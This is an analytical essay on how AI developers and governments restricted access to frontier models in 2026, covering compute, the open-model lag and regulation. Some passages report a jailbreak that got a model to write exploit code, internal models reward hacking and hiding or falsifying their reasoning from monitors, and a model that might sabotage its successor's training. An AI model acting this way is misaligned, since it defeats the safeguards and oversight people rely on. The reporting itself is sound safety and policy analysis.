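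Anthropic has since released two more versions of both models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. Version 5.2 was released the same way.

| Release | Public version | Restricted version | Price per million input and output tokens |
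|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | None | Mythos Preview | $25 and $125 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 for both |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10 and $50 for Fable |
| Late 2026 | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 for both |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same model, so a difference in compute can't explain who gets which version. Anthropic charges the same for both, including for a faster mode at twice the price. If anything, the public version needs slightly more compute, because its classifiers also have to run.

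The two versions should perform almost identically on most tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives one set of results for both, except on tests where the safeguards interfere. In a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic reports only Mythos's scores on its cybersecurity and protein-design tests, so the gap on those tests is unknown.

Anthropic also relaxes safeguards on publicly available models for some users. Security teams that pass its verification can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 to the public as the starting point for most everyday work. Approved users therefore have an advantage on several models with different prices, which suggests that scarce accelerators are not the reason for it.

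OpenAI has made similar arrangements. At the end of April 2026, Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber for a select group of approved users. Business Today's *OpenAI to roll out GPT-5.5-Cyber with restricted access* (2026) describes it as a response to Mythos Preview. Anthropic lists a cybersecurity score for "GPT-6 Cyber" in its column of results for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI also made a restricted cybersecurity version of its flagship.

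These pairs are good evidence that developers create tiers for reasons unrelated to serving costs, but not about models with different weights that a developer hasn't released in any form.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

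Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

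Anthropic called this a narrow jailbreak that revealed nothing dangerous. In its tests, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government's evidence is not public. But if the tests are right, the order removed a model from the market because of a capability that buyers could already get from cheaper models.

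Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. The approved organisations therefore regained access five days before the public, although Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable.

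The government also attached conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, and to work with officials on release procedures for future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

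None of this depended on how many accelerators Fable needed. But the order weakens the idea that a developer could avoid interference by keeping a model to itself, because a ban that applies to a company's own foreign employees restricts internal use as well as sales.

### GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the first case in which the US government asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The request came from the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology, which were still building a system for testing the security of new models.

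OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June with about 20 companies. Accounts differ on whether the government or OpenAI decided which companies got access. Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In its public announcement, quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".

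The arrangement was formally voluntary. An executive order that month had called for agencies to set up a system for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. But OpenAI received its request while Anthropic's models were offline under a compulsory order, so the company could see what refusing might lead to. The Decoder also doubted how voluntary the review was.

GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol was the most powerful, Terra balanced power with efficiency, and Luna was fast and cheap. The limit applied to all three, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, which lists Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. A developer short of accelerators might have held back Sol but would have had no reason to hold back Luna.

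The preview gave approved organisations access to the ordinary models before the public. Some of these organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards, which were never meant for public release.

The first customers had a short head start. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it aimed for a broad release within weeks. By 12 July, a little over two weeks after the release to about 20 customers, subscribers on the Plus, Business and Pro plans were using the model, and OpenAI was temporarily removing one of their usage limits.

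### Evidence of rationing

The terms on which Anthropic offered Fable 5 to its subscribers are the clearest recent evidence of a compute shortage. The company expected high demand and planned from the start to remove the model from its subscription plans after two weeks. Subscribers would then have to buy usage credits, paid for per token. MacRumors reported that Anthropic intended to return Fable to the plans when it had enough capacity, and Verdict reported that the company might extend the first period if capacity allowed.

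Anthropic then changed the terms several times.

| Date in 2026 | Terms for subscribers |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 included in paid plans until 22 June, then available only with usage credits |
| 12 June | Fable 5 suspended under export controls |
| 1 July | Included for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit, until 7 July |
| 8 July | Extended to 12 July |
| 12 July | Extended to 19 July |
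| 20 July | Permanent on Max and Team Premium plans, up to half of the limit; usage credits on Pro and Team Standard |

The first extension in July followed a backlash from users, according to Android Authority (2026). Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, attributed the next one to competition. GPT-5.6 Sol had turned out to be about as good as Fable, and OpenAI was winning customers who didn't know how long they would keep access to Anthropic's best model. He recalled that Anthropic had originally wanted to learn more about demand and available compute before committing.

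OpenAI acted as if it had more compute available. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI employee, announced that the company was temporarily removing the five-hour usage limit for subscribers and making Sol more efficient, so that each task would use less of their allowance. He also reported 6 million active users. OpenAI may have had idle accelerators, or it may have moved some from other work to win customers while Anthropic was hesitating.

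When Anthropic made Fable permanent on its more expensive plans, Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, wondered whether the company would have to cut back training to free enough GPUs. Anthropic hasn't said how it found the capacity. It spent heavily on short-term compute that quarter, so it may instead have rented the extra capacity at a premium.

The shortage was probably real, but it did not set a fixed limit on who could have the model. Anthropic offered more Fable when it stood to lose customers by offering less. So when Anthropic said it had too little capacity, that partly reflected how much it valued its other uses of the accelerators.

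The remaining limits depend on what users pay. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers on the Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, which use it up faster than other models. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan pay for Fable by the token, and the free plan does not include it.

At Fable 5.2's price, $20 buys 500,000 output tokens, as many as the hypothetical model used to reason through one long answer. A single difficult question could double a Pro subscriber's monthly bill, but Pro subscribers can still ask it, and they get the same model as Max subscribers.

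These limits may also be good for business, because leaving Anthropic's best model out of the $20 plan gives subscribers a reason to move to the $100 one. Outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between the plans comes from the cost of serving Fable and how much from the wish to sell upgrades.

### The models that nobody outside can use

The sources who told Mills about the stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI said the companies had struggled to make them safe enough to release.

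During reinforcement learning, more capable models are better at finding ways to score well without doing the task properly, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning that models write before they answer. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some employees think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

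The companies' own statements are more limited and do not amount to a decision to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security.

Employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, meaning they expected commercial pressure to lead to a release. This is the opposite of the theory that a developer withholds its best model to make more money, although the same executives might later find private use more profitable.

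The account relies on anonymous sources, some of whom want the companies to slow down, and it includes no measurement to support the claim that the private models are far more powerful. The best public sign of the gap is in mathematics, where unreleased models from both companies have helped produce new proofs. It is unclear how many of the companies' staff can use these models or how much compute the models require.

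### Stated reasons and motives

The table sorts the cases by the reason that the company, the government or, for the unreleased models, the employees gave.

| Stated reason | Case | Who had access | What happened next | Sign that compute mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public after two months | Leaked drafts on serving cost; later price cut |
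| Security | Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Vetted organisations | Still restricted | None; same model as Fable |
| Security | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved users | OpenAI offered relaxed versions of later models | None known |
| Government order | Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody, then some US organisations | Fable returned after 19 days | None |
| Government request | GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies | Subscribers had it by 12 July | None; the limit covered small models too |
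| Alignment failure | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Company staff | Still unreleased in late November 2026 | None reported |
| Compute | Launch of GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | $200-a-month subscribers | OpenAI promised it to $20 subscribers within about a week | Altman said OpenAI was out of GPUs |
| Compute | Fable 5 on subscription plans | Subscribers for a limited time, and anyone paying by the token | Permanent on the more expensive plans | Anthropic named capacity |
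| Commerce | Withdrawal of GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT users for some months | OpenAI replaced it with cheaper models | Very high price per token |

A company's stated reason for restricting a model is easiest to believe when the company acts on it. OpenAI asked for time to install GPUs and tied wider access to their arrival. Anthropic said it was waiting for safeguards, and it released Fable once it had them. Keeping a model private after the stated problem was solved would be good evidence of another motive. That test does not yet apply to the unreleased models, because nobody claims to have solved the problem of controlling them.

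When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model was both dangerous and expensive to serve, and either problem might have been enough to prevent a general release. Anthropic emphasised the danger. Even if it was sincere, outsiders can't tell whether it would have released a cheaper model with the same abilities, or restricted an equally expensive one without them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted compute shortages. Altman volunteered that OpenAI was out of GPUs, and Anthropic told subscribers that capacity would decide when Fable returned to their plans. The companies' silence about compute in the security cases is therefore some evidence that it wasn't the main reason for those restrictions. The evidence isn't strong, because companies have a motive to cite security and hide a shortage. Warning that a model is too dangerous advertises its power, whereas admitting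 scarce capacity may worry customers who depend on the service.

The government's motives are harder to judge, because its letter to Anthropic contained no details and the account of its request to OpenAI came from an unnamed source. Officials may have had evidence they couldn't publish. They may also have wanted to establish that developers need their consent before a release, and a short restriction would serve that purpose even if the model posed little new danger.

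The table also probably omits the cases that matter most to the commercial version of the two-tier argument, those in which a developer keeps a model to itself for profit. Such a developer doesn't have to announce that the model exists, whereas one that restricts a model for security has to tell its partners and usually tells the public.

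## How far the public lags, and what has been proposed

Getting a better model two weeks before everyone else gives a few users a slight advantage, but a lead of a year could give them a large one. Release dates, open-weight models and prices each offer a way to estimate the lag, but none covers models that a developer never announces.

### From a restricted model to a public one

The most direct way to measure the lag is to count the time from a restricted release to a public model of about the same strength. By this measure, the lags in 2026 were short. Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to paying subscribers a little over two weeks after its first 20 customers got access.

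The length of the public's lag depends heavily on the starting date. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. The lag is four months if counted from February and two if counted from the April announcement.

This method also leaves out every wait that hasn't ended. Anthropic and OpenAI staff have described unreleased models that are much stronger than the public ones, and nobody knows how long the public will wait for models that match them. An average of completed waits is therefore too low, and the error would be greatest if companies began to withhold models permanently. Even the wait for Mythos is only partly over. Fable matches it on most tasks, but Anthropic still reserves its full hacking abilities for approved users.

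### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can test an open-weight model, so there are far more data on these models than on restricted ones. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out the usual calculation:

> lag = release date of the open model − earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high

Epoch AI measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

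Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates the lag at 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used a measure from the research organisation METR, which rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, where length is the time the task takes a person.

The lag is longer on some specialised tests. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The newest figure for general ability is shorter, with Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, putting Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

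| Source | Date in 2026 | What the tests measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June | General ability, for GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla's report | September | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
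| Raschka | December | General ability, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train towards them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly lowers its score. Mozilla's estimate of the gap from METR's tasks, which are among the private tests the post mentions, is only 4.4 months, so the factor of two may not hold for recent models.

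All these figures count from the date a closed model's score became known, usually at release, so they leave out the time when only the developer had the model. Raschka puts another open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Counting back 177 days from 3 December gives 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, which suggests that Ergo had just reached Fable 5's score. But Anthropic had held Mythos, a model of the same class, since February. Measured from then, the lag would be nearly ten months instead of six.

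Published lags also depend on someone else running the open model. Mozilla compared models over the internet, at the hosts' prices, and found the best open one three points behind the closed leader. Tom's Hardware points out that the best open model that fits on a single server was 10 points behind the top score, and the best for a single GPU was 23 behind. A hospital that wants to keep its data on its own machines is therefore much further from the frontier than a company that can use a hosted copy of Kimi K3.

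A longer lag is partly good when the ability is dangerous. If Lee and Barry are right, a developer that releases a strong hacking model only to defenders gives them about half a year before attackers can download an equally capable model without safeguards.

### Why the same lag can mean a larger gap

A lag in months measures how long ago the leading models performed as well as the followers do now, and the leaders may have improved a lot since. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 had already scored 60.

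The furniture test is a more extreme case. Epoch AI reports that the best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that pace, a seven-month lag is about 36 percentage points, which could separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

METR's measure makes the relation easier to calculate, because the length of task that models can complete has grown roughly exponentially:

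> closed model's task length ÷ open model's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla estimates that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. With open models 4.4 months behind, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the best closed model can do 10-hour tasks, the best open one can do 5.7-hour tasks. Eleven months later, with the same lag and doubling time, the figures would be 40 and 23 hours. The ratio would be the same, but there would be many more tasks that only the closed model could finish.

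If progress also speeds up, the ratio between the two models' task lengths grows even if the lag stays the same. If the doubling time halved, a lag of 4.4 months would make the closed model's tasks three times as long as the open model's. This is a realistic possibility, because METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Patel applies the same reasoning to the models that companies use internally, and he expects the lag in months to grow as well.

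The evidence on open models doesn't yet show such a trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, but Raschka's latest figure is back at about three. Mozilla estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy for open models, so the projection deserves some caution.

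### The falling price of a fixed ability

Another way to measure how quickly the public catches up is to choose a level of ability, such as a test score, and track the lowest price at which any model reaches it. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is a 73-fold fall each year. At that rate, something that costs $100 would cost less than $2 a year later.

Anthropic's own prices fell more slowly. A million output tokens cost $125 from Mythos Preview in April and $40 from Fable 5.2 in November, a fall of 68% in seven months, or a rate of about sevenfold a year. The two estimates differ partly because one company's price list leaves out cheaper rivals. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 came within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on a programming test at less than a fifth of the cost per test.

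List prices are a poor guide to technical progress over short periods. OpenAI's price per input token fell 37-fold in two months when GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4.5, largely because GPT-4.5 had been unusually expensive. Price per token also doesn't reflect changes in how many tokens a model uses. Two models with equal test scores may still differ at work that the tests don't cover.

Even free access to older models would not close the gap at the frontier, because their users would still lack the newest models' abilities. The gap remains whether or not frontier prices rise. Leicht writes that frontier abilities have grown more expensive month by month for years. Anthropic's list prices for its best models fell in 2026, though a customer's bill for a hard task may still have risen if newer models reason for longer.

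### What regulators can see of internal models

Toby Ord warns in his report for GovAI that companies can make their best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Governments would then have to make policy without knowing how advanced the technology was. People who have never tried a strong model are also less likely to support strict rules for it, so public opinion would shift late. The eventual release would be a bigger shock.

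Ord points out that a model can pass the compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act during training, but the Act requires oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market. This is broadly right, although a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training ends. However, the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer that never intends to sell a model in Europe may have nothing to report.

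California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They don't have to publish a report on a new model until they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident.

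These duties concern a model's dangers, not its general ability. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Officials in California might learn that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon, but not that it was two years ahead of released models at mathematics or could do most of a company's research.

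Internal use may already be extensive. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked letter from Situational Awareness, an investment fund. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of Claude usage, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. A leaked letter to investors is weak evidence for an exact share, but the reported increase is consistent with the growth in Anthropic's R&D spending.

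### What a thief could do with the weights

Because a replica needs so few accelerators, stolen weights are useful to someone who could never have trained the model. The invented model's 4 terabytes of weights fit on a single large hard disk. A thief could run them on 100 rented H100s for $200 an hour and avoid the $168 million training run. With the newest chips and lower precision, 14 accelerators might be enough. A government that watches for clusters of 100,000 accelerators would not notice so few.

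A thief who stole a model's weights still couldn't take over the developer's business, because serving the public takes a large fleet of chips. In the GovAI report, Ord adds the qualification that if future models owe more of their strength to long reasoning, most of the expense will be in running them, which theft doesn't reduce. Ord imagines a hundredfold increase in the compute used per task, which would make stolen weights much less attractive to anyone who wanted to sell the model widely.

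Ord's argument is less reassuring if a thief wants only a few tasks done, such as finding out how to make a biological weapon. On a nearly idle replica of the invented model, output costs about $110 per million tokens, so an answer with 500,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $55. A thousand such answers would cost at most $55,000. Ord adds that longer reasoning makes more models strong enough for such a task, so the thief wouldn't need to steal the best one.

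Every site that runs a replica holds a copy of the weights. Leicht expects the risk of theft to make developers wary of hosting models abroad, since many countries have not begun to secure their data centres. That risk is a reason to limit the number of sites, but not necessarily the number of users, because a developer can serve customers worldwide from a few well-guarded sites.

Anthropic has already slowed its work partly for this reason. The Straits Times reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters.

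### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for a US law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build the next generation of models, and Amodei wants to prevent this from happening without human involvement.

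His speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would keep the cycle of models improving later models from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work.

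METR's finding gives a rough upper limit on the progress lost to the wait. If AI help doubles the speed of progress, a developer that went without it for 90 days would lose about 45 days. The real loss should be smaller, since the developer could keep using its previous model. But even a few weeks matter in a close race. Amodei, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says the leading US developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A federal law would delay all the US companies equally, but not their Chinese rivals. To address this, Amodei proposes that the US keep its export controls on chips and seek an agreement with China.

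The 90-day wait would slow the growth of the gap between internal and public models but would not give the public access to anything, because a developer could keep a new model secret for the 90 days and then use it to develop its successor. Anthropic's current precautions delay public access, because the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

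Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay or the 14-day rule. The company chose the original date for pre-training, and it decides which work is exempt as safety work. Outside evaluators could in principle check both, and METR has been assessing Anthropic's models and practices since October. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

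A mandatory rule would answer part of this objection but raise another. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, told his followers that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks that Amodei has not considered how to control the officials who would control AI, and that the established companies would end up writing the rules. The June order against Fable 5 gives some support to his worry about officials, since the government gave Anthropic no details of the danger it saw.

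Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, as UA.News reports. Either limit would apply to a company's private models as well as its public ones, but someone would have to measure the ability of models that only the company can test.

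### Patel's amendment

Patel supports the waiting period but would add the condition that a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. He hopes this would expose faults in the model's behaviour, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and stop a leading company from gathering too much power.

The amendment would not force a company to release every model, or to release one before its safeguards were ready. Patel would allow different safeguards for different users. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable was also on sale. The public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to develop their own models during the wait.

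Some people consider the best models too dangerous to release, and Patel replies that such models are also too dangerous to build their successors. This reply is persuasive for a model that deceives its monitors, but less so for one that does whatever its user asks. Some members of the public will try to trick the model into designing a weapon, whereas the company's own researchers are not trying to do so. A developer could therefore have a model that is safe enough for its staff but not for millions of strangers, and the amendment would make the developer wait until it could prevent strangers from misusing the model.

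Ninety days without incident would also be weaker evidence of safety than Patel seems to think. AdamYedidia finds the amendment a big improvement on Amodei's version but doubts this part of the argument. If the public model refuses to do frontier AI research, the public never tests it on the work that worries Patel, and a model that behaved well for programmers and students might still sabotage the training of its successor.

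The condition would also need to define public release. Under a loose definition, a company could comply by charging $1,000 per million tokens or by accepting a few hundred users a day. A strict definition would force the company to move accelerators from research to serving, which would slow its next model further, and would give competitors 90 days to train on the outputs. The amendment also covers only one private use of a model, so a developer could still keep its best model secret and use it to write software for sale.

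### Data centres in exchange for access

Leicht is concerned with countries that could lose access to American models. He proposes that US allies offer American companies good terms for building data centres, such as subsidised electricity, in return for a contract that guarantees access to frontier models. If a company broke the contract, the country could cut off the data centre's power, making the company's expensive building useless. If the US government tried to restrict access, the companies that had paid for the data centres would lobby against it.

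The arrangement would address scarcity by adding accelerators, and politics by creating a reason to share them. Basic access would need only a small part of a large site. Ten replicas of the invented model, running on 1,000 accelerators in total, could handle about 11,000 requests at once.

The guarantee would be weakest when the country most needed it. A contract with an ally would hardly have entitled Anthropic to refuse the US government's order in June to cut off all foreign nationals. If the ally had then cut the site's power, it would have punished Anthropic for obeying the law and lost any other services the site provided. Leicht acknowledges that investors would want compensation for that risk. He thinks countries also need some fallback of their own, and that better security at foreign data centres would remove one reason for keeping models in the US.

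### Disclosure

In his GovAI report, Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. He also sees a case for regulating the company as a whole instead of each model it sells, so that the rules would apply whether or not a model reached the market. According to UA.News, Amodei's first principle would go partway toward this by requiring risk assessments before training and before internal use, and public reports of serious incidents.

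Disclosure requires almost no accelerators and doesn't give anyone access to a dangerous model. It would let outsiders measure the public's wait before it ends, which the methods based on release dates can't do, but it wouldn't shorten that wait.

Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law can specify reports that are hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. Developers would find it harder to game reports of plain facts than reports of their judgements about risk. A developer could tell a regulator the date it finished training its strongest model, the model's scores on a fixed set of tests, and how many staff and accelerators were using it. Competitors would value this information, so companies would probably resist publishing it, and a regulator might have to keep some of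 it confidential.
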